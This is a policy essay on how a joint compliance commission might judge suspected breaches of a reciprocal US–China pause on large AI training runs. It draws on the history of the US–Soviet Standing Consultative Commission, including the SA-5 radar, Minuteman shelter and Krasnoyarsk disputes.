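# Joint commissions for judging suspected breaches of a reciprocal AI pause

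## Why a reciprocal AI pause would need a body to hear complaints

In a reciprocal AI pause, each of two rivals halts specified AI training for as long as the other does. No such pause exists as of December 2026. The obvious pair is the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Some arms agreements between rivals have come with a joint commission, a standing body in which the parties' own representatives hear doubts about whether each side is complying. It is an open question whether a similar commission could settle a complaint about AI training before the accusing side resumed training.

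The idea of slowing AI down by agreement gained ground in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the latest wave of interest to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Several heads of AI companies then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems, and one of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued that this would require cooperation between Washington and Beijing. At first, President Trump called the fears a conspiracy to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering on behalf of the United States. The rhetoric has cooled since, but a pause between the two governments would still begin with a good deal of suspicion.

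### A simple pause and its trigger

Suppose State A and State B each promise not to carry out any training run above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each may resume larger runs if the other breaks the limit. In a training run, a developer feeds data to an AI model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that the run takes.

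By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over the limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

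Lawmakers have set compute thresholds before. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. These thresholds only imposed duties on large runs, whereas a pause would forbid them, so how each side counted compute would matter much more.

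The two states could honestly disagree about how to count training compute. State B might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stop, and weeks later start a second run of the same size from where the first ended. State B's lawyers could call this two runs under the limit, while State A's could call it one run over the limit. The states could also disagree about how to count the reinforcement learning that developers add after the main training, and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Washington and Beijing have not got far with such definitions. Before their first AI talks of 2026, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

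A trigger is conduct by one side that entitles the other to end or suspend its own pause. In the example, the trigger is a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. State A will almost never observe such a run directly. It will instead suspect one, and the simple pause has no rule about who decides whether the suspicion is correct.

The general law of treaties does not fill the gap well. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party to a bilateral treaty may invoke the other's material breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, and the complaining state is the first to judge whether a breach has occurred. The convention normally requires at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, which State A would surely plead. The United States has never ratified the convention, and the two governments might prefer a political understanding outside treaty law.

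### Two ways to be wrong

State A's satellites might pick up a large new data centre in State B, drawing far more power than anyone had declared. The chips inside might be training a forbidden model, or they might be running an older one for millions of users, which the pause allows.

State A can make two mistakes when it suspects State B of breaking the pause. It might resume training over a false alarm. State B, which has kept its promise, would then see State A training above the limit, reasonably conclude that the trigger for resuming had occurred, and resume too, so the pause would collapse even though nobody had cheated. Or State A might keep waiting while State B really is training, and find out only when State B's new model appears.

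Some invented numbers show how awkward the position is. Say that State A starts out believing there is a 5% chance that State B is cheating. Say too that a power draw like this one would turn up in 80% of the cases where State B was cheating and in 10% of the cases where it was not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then puts the chance of cheating at

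(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The alarm is probably false, but most defence ministries would act on a 30% chance that a rival was secretly building a stronger system.

If State A acted only on stronger signs, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cheating. Acting on weaker signs would have the reverse effect. Where to set the bar depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from resuming. Moving the bar can't reduce both errors at once, but better information can. Suppose State A had a second check, independent of the first, which a cheating state would fail 80% of the time and an honest state 10% of the time. A failed check would raise the 30% probability of cheating to about 77%, and a clean one would lower it to about 9%.

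A body that hears complaints would be one way to get a second check, though its value would depend heavily on what the check involved. A visit to the data centre might be nearly as reliable as the invented figures above assume. An explanation from State B alone would be much less reliable, because a state that was cheating could provide one too.

Suspicion can also do damage before anyone resumes training. State A may keep to the pause for now but get ready to resume, assembling chips and preparing data for a run it could start within days. On State B's satellite images, those preparations would look much like cheating. A body that State A could ask about the first data centre might stop each state's suspicion from increasing the other's, provided that State A used it early.

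A standing procedure for complaints seems useful even though states can already talk through embassies and foreign ministers. Without one, the two governments would have to settle who meets, which records State B must show and how long it has to reply, just when they trusted each other least. A procedure would also make pretexts somewhat harder to use. If State A wanted to leave the pause, it could otherwise cite the power draw and go. If the agreement required it to bring a complaint first, others could more easily recognise a departure without one as a pretext. A formal hearing might still help a cheat, who could go on training while the members argued. That worry is serious, and the answer to it depends on how fast the body could work and what each side had to do in the meantime.

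### Four kinds of body

People use the words "monitor", "commission" and "hotline" loosely, but the bodies they refer to do quite different work. Comparing how each would handle a suspicious data centre helps show the differences.

An inspectorate gathers facts. The best-known inspectorate belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and checks nuclear sites and materials. An AI inspectorate might visit a data centre, examine its records and report that the chips had spent the past month on one very large job. It would be the wrong body to decide whether two consecutive runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP count as a single run, because that depends on what the parties meant.

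A compliance commission is a standing body in which the parties' representatives discuss doubts about whether an agreement is being kept. State A's delegates would ask about a suspected breach, State B's would answer or decline to, and the two could agree on a remedy or a clearer counting rule. The delegates take instructions from their capitals, so none of them is neutral, and if State B denies everything the commission may have no way forward. The main precedents are the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission on missiles, the Joint Commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the bodies of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they vary greatly in how much they can do beyond talking.

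With a court or arbitrator, outsiders hear both sides and issue a decision that binds them, even if one side strongly objects. This would deal with the two-runs problem. But a court needs the consent of the states before it, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states. Cases there also tend to last for years, while the cluster in the earlier example needed 29 days.

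A hotline, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, only carries messages. State A could use one at any hour to ask State B what was happening at a data centre, and a quick, frank reply might ease tensions. But State B would have no duty to reply, and a hotline has no members who could assess the answer.

One agreement can combine these functions, and an AI pause would probably need more than one of them. Inspectors would have to check complaints about how chips were used, and a commission or court would have to settle complaints about what the limit means. A hotline could only pass these complaints along.

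### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk (Watson, 2024, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*). The Americans sent technical experts, whereas the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments agreed later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's commerce ministry announced that a first session took place in September as part of a round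 of trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced two arrangements. The first was a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) called it an "AI dialogue". The next exchange was due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The second arrangement was a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that some people had likened it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*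 (2026) pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not define "incident".

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's lead on the subject, said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

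Trump and Xi met on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carried the Chinese state account, in which Xi calls in general terms for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the channel or any session of the dialogue. The one specific result came from Bessent, who said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work.

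By early December, no public report had described a separate November session or a working channel. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The dialogue is a place to exchange views and the channel is a hotline, and neither is a pause or a compliance body. Nothing in the published terms limits anyone's training, so neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise to limit it. The hotline also doesn't seem meant for complaints. In EconoTimes' summary, Bessent's idea is that each side should promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving *its own* models. A state that suspected a breach would need to ask about the *other* side's models and have some claim to an answer.

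Strengthening either arrangement would meet resistance in both capitals. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, as Stan reported. Trump told the November gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A two-party commission would be much more limited than global governance, but it would still give a foreign government a standing right to ask about American laboratories. It is also uncertain who would sit on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies that help govern frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for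 risk-reduction diplomacy with China, where responsibility is also scattered.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would welcome mutual exchange on incident reporting and model evaluation but would refuse to join compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She was not speaking for the government, but her condition suggests that Beijing would be more likely to accept a commission with equal membership and jointly written rules than an American-designed inspectorate.

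## Confidential talks: the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with doubts about compliance with two arms agreements they had signed in Moscow that May. The commission had equal membership and jointly written rules. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited each side's defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

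Much of what outsiders know about the commission's handling of complaints comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). It is the transcript of a secret hearing on 25 September 1979, which the committee released six weeks later with the classified passages removed. The main witnesses were Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner at the time, and Sidney Graybeal, who had held the post from 1973 to 1976. The committee annexed a State Department paper from July 1979 that gives an account of each complaint. The witnesses and the department had some reason to make the commission look good, because the Senate was then deciding whether to approve SALT II, a further treaty that would rely on the commission.

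### The charter

The Americans first proposed a forum for compliance questions in the second week of the talks, in November 1969, according to a paper in the Ford Presidential Library. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty later set out the commission's tasks. Its members would consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They would also discuss unintended interference with national technical means (the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote monitoring) and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. They could take up amendments and proposals for new limits. Each side would also supply information that either thought necessary for confidence in compliance, but only voluntarily.

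The reference to ambiguity was useful because it let a government ask about something odd without first alleging a breach. The clause on information was much weaker, because a state under suspicion had to hear the question but didn't have to produce records or open a site.

In a memorandum of 21 December 1972, the two governments agreed that each would appoint a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted. In practice the two sides, which they called components, were closely matched. In 1976 the American commissioner was a civilian with a brigadier general as his deputy, and the Soviet commissioner was a brigadier general with a civilian deputy.

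The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session, which would open "as soon as possible" after reasonable notice. It first met on 30 May 1973 and opened its sixteenth session on 21 August 1979. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) gives dates for the first eight sessions, which lasted between 17 and 79 days, with gaps of 39 days to five months between them. The commissioners could write to each other between sessions, but the 29-day training run in the earlier example could have started and finished within any of those gaps.

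Buchheim told the senators that complaints took up only a small fraction of the sessions. Most of the work was writing detailed procedures for carrying out the agreements.

The commission had no vote, no judge and no power to penalise anyone. Everard writes in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that a commissioner could appear as plaintiff, defendant or negotiator, depending on his instructions, but that the commission could not rule on who was at fault or order anyone to stop. *SCC*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that the commission could therefore succeed only when the leaders in both capitals wanted a solution. Any agreed result needed the consent of the accused side, which is a difficulty for every two-party body.

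### The path of a complaint

On the American side, a complaint began when intelligence agencies reported what they had seen. Policy officials judged whether it might be a breach. An interagency group then reviewed the evidence and set out the options, and the president decided whether to raise the matter in Geneva.

Officials had no fixed criteria for that decision. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they tried to avoid exposing intelligence sources, annoying everyone with trivia, or spending more intelligence effort on a subject than it was worth. The question also had to relate to a term in an agreement. Beyond that, he thought the choice was ad hoc and probably should be.

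A complaint always gives the accused some clue about what the accuser can detect. The American delegation therefore included a senior intelligence officer who advised on what it could safely reveal. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising or defending a complaint. But he warned that the Soviets might use the commission to find out how good American intelligence was, and he thought their uncertainty was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

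Once the president had approved a complaint, the American commissioner presented it in Geneva, often after giving advance notice. The Soviet delegates reported it to Moscow and came back with a prepared reply. Everard describes them as unable to discuss anything outside their written directives. On sensitive matters, the Soviet commissioner preferred to meet with only the commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries present. He hinted to Graybeal that these questions went to the highest level, which Graybeal took to mean Brezhnev and the Politburo.

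Declassified minutes suggest how much the delegates depended on their capitals. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) covers the last night of the third session, when the two sides were finishing their rules for dismantling weapons. At 10.30 p.m. on 18 June 1974 the Soviet deputy commissioner, Viktor Karpov, telephoned Graybeal to say that word had just come from Moscow. The delegations met in Geneva half an hour later and settled a paragraph about the shipyards where each side could scrap submarines. They initialled all the documents before 3.15 the next morning, less than five hours after Karpov's call. Graybeal proposed telling the press only that there had been a one-hour meeting on the 18th and a two-hour meeting on the 19th, to avoid speculation about the strange hours.

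The US side could also be slow. It first raised complaints in the commission at a special session that the CIA's list dates to 28 January–13 February 1975. According to Henry Kissinger's briefing paper for President Ford (Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*), four issues were raised there. Minutes of the National Security Council (1975) show that Ford, Kissinger, the defence secretary and the director of central intelligence met for just under an hour on 5 March to discuss SALT compliance. The next regular session opened on 24 March, but a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists dates the presidential instructions for it to 26 March.

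An exchange could end with an explanation that the accuser accepted, a change in the accused side's conduct, or an agreed text that clarified the rule. The dispute over the SA-5 radar led to nearly all of these outcomes.

### The SA-5 radar, 1973–1985

The SA-5 was a Soviet air-defence missile system. Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred each side from giving such systems the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The fear was that a country with air-defence sites across its territory could quietly upgrade them into the nationwide missile defence that the treaty prohibited.

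The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". On 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the signing, the Americans had announced their own definition in a unilateral statement that did not bind the Soviet Union. They would consider a radar to have been tested this way if, for example, it took measurements of a target during re-entry, the last part of a missile's flight, or if it worked alongside an ABM interceptor or ABM radar in a test at the same range. They exempted radars used only for range safety or for recording tests (instrumentation).

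In 1973 and 1974, the United States saw signs during Soviet missile tests that an SA-5 air-defence radar was tracking strategic missiles as they came down towards an ABM test range. The State Department annex gives two plausible explanations. The Soviets might have been using the radar as instrumentation, to measure their own missiles precisely. Or they might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, or collecting data for a new system that could defend against both aircraft and missiles. American analysts thought an upgrade would require many more tests, of a significantly different form, and visible changes to the rest of the system, but they saw no such changes.

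The United States therefore had time to wait. Even on the worst interpretation of the evidence, the Soviet Union was still some way from a working missile defence, and more signs would be visible before it had one. A state that suspected forbidden AI training might not have as much time or warning.

By Graybeal's account, the complaint could not have come before the special session of January and February 1975, a year or more after the first sightings. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the delay had good and sufficient reasons. Both governments took the commission seriously, he said, and the Americans wanted to be sure of their facts before using it.

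The Soviet delegates replied that they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. They added that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation, citing the Americans' own 1972 statement. Graybeal admitted to the senators that the statement "may have hurt us". Soon afterwards, the radar activity stopped.

The complaint may well have caused the change, but the Soviets may also have stopped because they had already collected the measurements they wanted. The American government treated the case as a success, although the Soviets conceded nothing and the State Department's account does not establish what the radar had been doing. The United States did not need to know why the activity had ended, because it could see that it had and kept watching for any resumption.

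The disputed phrase still had no agreed meaning. The Standing Consultative Commission (1977) held a five-year review of the whole treaty from 4 to 21 November 1977, and its members worked on several unclear provisions over that year and the next. On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an Agreed Statement that dealt with the term. Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, set out how the parties understood it:

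- The term would not apply to radars that a state built and used only as instruments for testing weapons or military equipment.
- The most powerful phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, could serve as test instruments only at the agreed ABM test ranges. The dividing line was a "potential" of three million, meaning average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres.
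- Phased-array radars below that line could measure strategic missiles in flight only at those ranges or at places where test missiles came down.
- If a missile merely passed through a radar's field of view, this would not count as tracking.
- Any future doubt about a particular radar would come back to the commission.

*Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* used matching words for the Soviet side. The Soviets thus got their exemption for instrumentation radars in a joint text, and the Americans got limits on where those radars could be placed. An SA-5 radar would have had trouble qualifying for the exemption because it was not built solely as a test instrument. The Agreed Statement covered air-defence radars at test ranges in a separate section.

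The commissioners tightened that section on 6 June 1985. Their *Common Understanding* (1985) barred each side from launching a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from one, while air-defence equipment was operating there, unless a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly. A state that switched on its air defences for that reason during a launch had to notify the other side as soon as possible, and within 30 days, and describe what had happened. Further information or consultation was voluntary.

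This rule was better than the one at issue in the SA-5 dispute. In 1975 the two sides argued over a radar's purpose, which is hard to judge from remote monitoring. After 1985 they could ask whether the radar had been operating during a launch. The same approach might help an AI commission if its members could write limits that an outsider can measure.

The last text came roughly 12 years after the first sightings, though the activity had stopped soon after the complaint. When the United States announced the 1985 understanding, along with another on reducing the risk of nuclear war, an American official said that they "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

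### A Soviet complaint: the Minuteman shelters

The Soviets also had complaints, and Graybeal considered one of them legitimate. It concerned the American silos for Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile. The Interim Agreement barred deliberate concealment that impeded the other side's national technical means, but it did not require either side to change its current construction and overhaul practices.

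American crews had put shelters over the silos since 1962 to keep the weather off while they worked. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, as crews modernised and hardened the silos, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and 12 were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets could not see what went on underneath and asked the United States to stop using the shelters.

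The State Department annex to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing describes what followed. The Americans answered that the shelters were only protection from the weather. In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said that the smaller ones still impeded verification. The Americans replied that they had always complied and did not need to do more. In November 1978 the Soviets raised the subject again in the SALT II negotiations, arguing that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from silos for the multiple-warhead version. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on them into SALT II.

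If the American account is right, the complaint was a false alarm, but the accused side eventually gave way anyway. Removing the shelters was easy because they were only a convenience. Even so, the concession came more than two years after the first change in size, and in a different forum.

Soviet complaints also had a tactical use. Buchheim said that the time spent on compliance was split about equally between the two sides' activities, and that the Soviets insisted on this. If their own conduct was getting too much attention, they would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal considered the complaint about 177 abandoned Atlas and Titan launchers an example of this. The United States had deactivated them all by the end of 1966, and some had passed into private hands. His delegation supplied details and photographs, and the discussion ended in mid-1975. The number of complaints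 before a joint commission may therefore be a poor guide to how much cheating there is.

### A breach the Soviets acknowledged

The Interim Agreement let the Soviets build more submarine missile launchers, but every one above 740 had to replace an older launcher. Under procedures that the commission wrote and the two foreign ministers signed on 3 July 1974, the state had to begin dismantling the older launcher by the day the new submarine started sea trials. For launchers on land, it had to finish within four months. The procedures were very detailed. For example, after removing the doors, rails and launch tubes from an old silo, the state had to leave the hole open for six months before filling it in, and any rebuilding had to be detectable by national technical means.

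Each side reported its progress at the start of every regular session. At a session in 1975, American intelligence expected the Soviets to report being six launchers over the 740 mark, but they reported being 23 over. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that his colleagues checked the Soviet number and found it correct, and that the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers to make up for the excess.

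By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 replaced launchers to dismantle and were falling behind. The United States decided to complain, but before it could, the Soviets acknowledged that they had not dismantled 41 of them on time. They blamed technical problems, promised to catch up by 1 June, and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines start sea trials until they had. The State Department concluded that they met both conditions. Some small departures from the procedures continued afterwards, but the department judged that none of the old launchers could fire a missile or quickly return to service.

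Graybeal called this a clear violation of the procedures, and the only Soviet violation he knew of. Howard Stoertz, another intelligence official, thought the admission must have been difficult for Moscow and would have needed approval at the highest level.

The rule the Soviets admitted breaking was the most exact one. It gave them a number and a date to meet and required them to report on both, and they knew that American satellites could check the report. Failing to report the breach would have been a second breach, and an easy one to detect. The remedy also limited the harm, because the Soviets could not send more replacement submarines to sea trials until they had caught up. This was the closest the commission came to a penalty, and it depended on Soviet agreement.

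### The other American complaints

By 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance issues. The six not yet described ended in various ways, according to the State Department annex.

| What the United States saw | Why it asked | How the matter ended |
|---|---|---|
| Silos of a new design at missile sites, 1973 | They might have held additional missiles | The Soviets explained that they were launch-control posts, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977 |
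| Growing concealment around weapons programmes, 1974 | Satellites might have lost sight of limited items | By early 1975 the practice no longer seemed to be expanding |
| The SS-19, larger than earlier Soviet "light" missiles | The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles but did not define them by size | The subject moved to the SALT II talks, which produced a dividing line |
| Inaccurate Soviet reports on dismantled ABM test launchers | Several launchers fell short of the detailed procedures | Washington said that it expected accurate reports in future |
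| A new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, October 1975 | It might have meant an additional ABM test range | The Soviets acknowledged Kamchatka as an existing range, and the commission clarified the rule for new ones |
| A large net over a test silo, early 1977 | It could have hidden a change in the silo's size | The Soviets denied that the rule applied, then removed the net |

Buchheim told Senator Charles Percy in a written answer that, in every case, either the Soviets had stopped the practice or later information had allayed American concerns. That is too generous for the SS-19. The Soviets kept deploying it, and SALT II then took its size as the upper limit for light missiles. The United States had failed to get a limit on missile volume in 1972, so it could rely only on another unilateral statement. Graybeal said that nobody working on the issue should have thought the text solved the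 problem. A commission could clarify a rule that both sides had accepted, but it was unlikely to secure a limit that one side had already refused.

### Privacy and its critics

The commission's regulations, which took effect on 30 May 1973, required it to work in private. It could publish its proceedings only with the express consent of both commissioners. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this rule gave neither commissioner a veto over his government, which could still release results.

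Buchheim thought that privacy had contributed substantially to the commission's success because it let delegates speak unusually candidly, even using the word "cheating" with each other. He believed the Soviets would tolerate almost anything said to them in a closed room but would react badly to the same accusation in public. Graybeal added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that somebody had violated the agreements and that the whole structure was collapsing. The Soviet scholar Alexei Arbatov, whom Everard quotes, argued that misunderstandings were unavoidable in such complicated treaties and that publicity would turn technical details into political quarrels.

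The cases fit this argument reasonably well, since the Soviets could switch off a radar or admit to being late without publicly backing down. But the talks were never completely private. Stories about Soviet violations appeared in the American press before the special session of 1975, and the Soviets complained about them in the commission. Graybeal still regarded that session as the start of useful exchanges on compliance.

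Critics believed the secrecy protected cheats. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, accused the Soviets in Reader's Digest of violating the treaties repeatedly and flagrantly. Four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson wrote in the Washington Post that the Soviets had exceeded their launcher limit and then lied about dismantling the old launchers. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked Graybeal why he thought Anderson was wrong about the limit, but the start of Graybeal's answer is deleted from the published transcript.

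Senator Edmund Muskie questioned what the president meant by telling the public that the commission had satisfactorily resolved every issue. He said people were more inclined to believe a specific charge that nobody specifically answered than a general assurance. A dispute in the 1980s supports his point. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* alleged that the Soviets had repeatedly tested air-defence missiles in an ABM mode since the Carter years. The State Department had reported in 1979 that it had observed no such tests. Readers without a security clearance had little means of judging which account was right.

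One of the critics' weaker charges came from Senator Gordon Humphrey. He complained that the Soviets had started building the launch-control silos in 1970, but that the United States didn't ask about them until 1973 and didn't accept the Soviet explanation until 1977. Everard replies that American analysts had spotted the silos by 1972 but mistaken them for ordinary missile silos. When more appeared in early 1973, the United States questioned them within about six months. He also points out that the commission held only eight routine meetings over the next four years. This is a fair defence against the charge of a cover-up, though it also shows that the process was slow.

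Senator John Glenn worried that some complaints would never reach Geneva, because an administration that had worked hard to win support for a treaty would be reluctant to announce violations soon afterwards. Graybeal thought the treaty's supporters had every reason to raise doubts early, since unresolved doubts would undermine it. Both motives are plausible, and only someone outside the administration could check which one had determined a particular decision. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding that the commission reached, but Buchheim knew of no arrangement for telling them about suspicions that officials had considered and decided not to raise. McCrory said that the intelligence committee had access to the monitoring reports, so its members could have worked out that there had been such a suspicion.

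Glenn had the stronger argument on this point. Buchheim and Graybeal made a good case for closed discussions while a complaint was pending, but that doesn't justify a government keeping its own legislators from learning which complaints it has dropped. Graybeal himself suggested that Congress might have a part in the internal review. He also thought that the results of the discussions should be reviewed again for possible publication.

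Publishing results does not seem to have done much damage. In February 1978 the United States released a paper on Soviet compliance, and the following month the Soviets objected that it breached the commission's privacy. But they kept working in the commission, and that November the two commissioners initialled their statement on radar testing.

The political climate did more harm. According to Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and public allegations of cheating left its members less room for useful talks. Graybeal himself eventually grew less satisfied with the commission's record. In *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988), he and Krepon wrote that it had not satisfactorily resolved the newer disputes, including one over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in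 Siberia.

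## When consultation stalled: Krasnoyarsk, the INF missile dispute, New START and US–China maritime talks

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a harder test for the Standing Consultative Commission than the complaints of the 1970s. Building it violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union took six years to admit this. Commissions have since stalled over a Russian cruise missile and over inspections under the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, and China has repeatedly called off maritime safety talks with the United States. A better-designed forum would have helped with only some of these failures.

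### Krasnoyarsk, 1983–1989

American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar in satellite photographs in July 1983. It stood in central Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border, and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence, and because such radars took years to build, the rule gave the other side plenty of warning of such a defence.

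The treaty did not restrict where a state could put radars for tracking objects in space. Everard recounts that when the United States called for the radar's removal in the commission in September 1983, the Soviet delegates replied that it was for space tracking. The Americans pointed out that it looked like other Soviet early-warning radars and closed a gap in their coverage. As with the SA-5, the two sides were arguing about what a radar was for, but this one was years from completion and could not yet be observed in use.

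Everard argues that an unfinished radar was only a potential violation, since the treaty never defined "deploy". On that reading, a radar would become illegal only when somebody switched it on, and the other side would lose the years of warning the rule was meant to provide. An AI pause would have to settle whether a computing cluster that a state had built but not yet used was already a violation.

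The Soviet Union may have committed the breach to save money. Everard cites a former Soviet general's estimate that a site on the permafrost further north would have cost about a billion roubles, compared with some 350 million for the one near Krasnoyarsk. Members of the US Congress who visited in September 1987 found that the buildings had windows and no protection against nuclear blast, which made the radar poorly suited to directing a missile defence.

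The Soviets, in turn, objected to the United States replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England with modern ones, which Moscow considered new radars in forbidden places. Everard reports that many analysts thought these a worse breach than Krasnoyarsk. In October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans gave up both projects, but Washington refused.

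Meanwhile, the commission kept meeting, to little effect. The Soviets requested a special session in July 1986 about Reagan's decision to stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons, and it ended with the Soviets rejecting his alternative. By early 1987 Reagan had also raised the issue of Soviet compliance in person with Mikhail Gorbachev, at Geneva and Reykjavik. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he found that construction was continuing and that the Soviets had corrected nothing.

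The American delegates had little room to negotiate at the treaty's five-yearly review, held in Geneva from 24 to 31 August 1988. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed them to demand that the Soviets demolish both radar buildings and blow up the foundations. If the Soviets refused, the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach. The delegates were not to negotiate over compliance, enter technical discussions, or ask for information unless it concerned correcting the violations. The directive also called a second session of the Standing Consultative Commission that year unnecessary, although the two governments had agreed in 1972 to hold at least two a year.

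Viktor Karpov, who had been the Soviet deputy commissioner in 1974, was now a senior foreign ministry official. A U.S. State Department editorial note describes his talks with William Burns, the head of the American delegation. At a private lunch on 24 August, Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to disable everything except its space-tracking functions and let American inspectors confirm this. He also hinted that Moscow might destroy the radar if the two countries jointly expressed satisfaction with the treaty. Six days later he said he had no authority to promise destruction, which a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed. He suggested that the two countries run the radar together. Washington told Burns to refuse, and the review ended the next day without a joint statement.

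Burns had good reason to reject these offers. The Soviets could have reversed the modifications later, and a jointly run radar would still have been standing if the treaty collapsed. But the American instructions limited the review to whether the Soviets would demolish the radar, and nobody present had the authority to agree to demolition.

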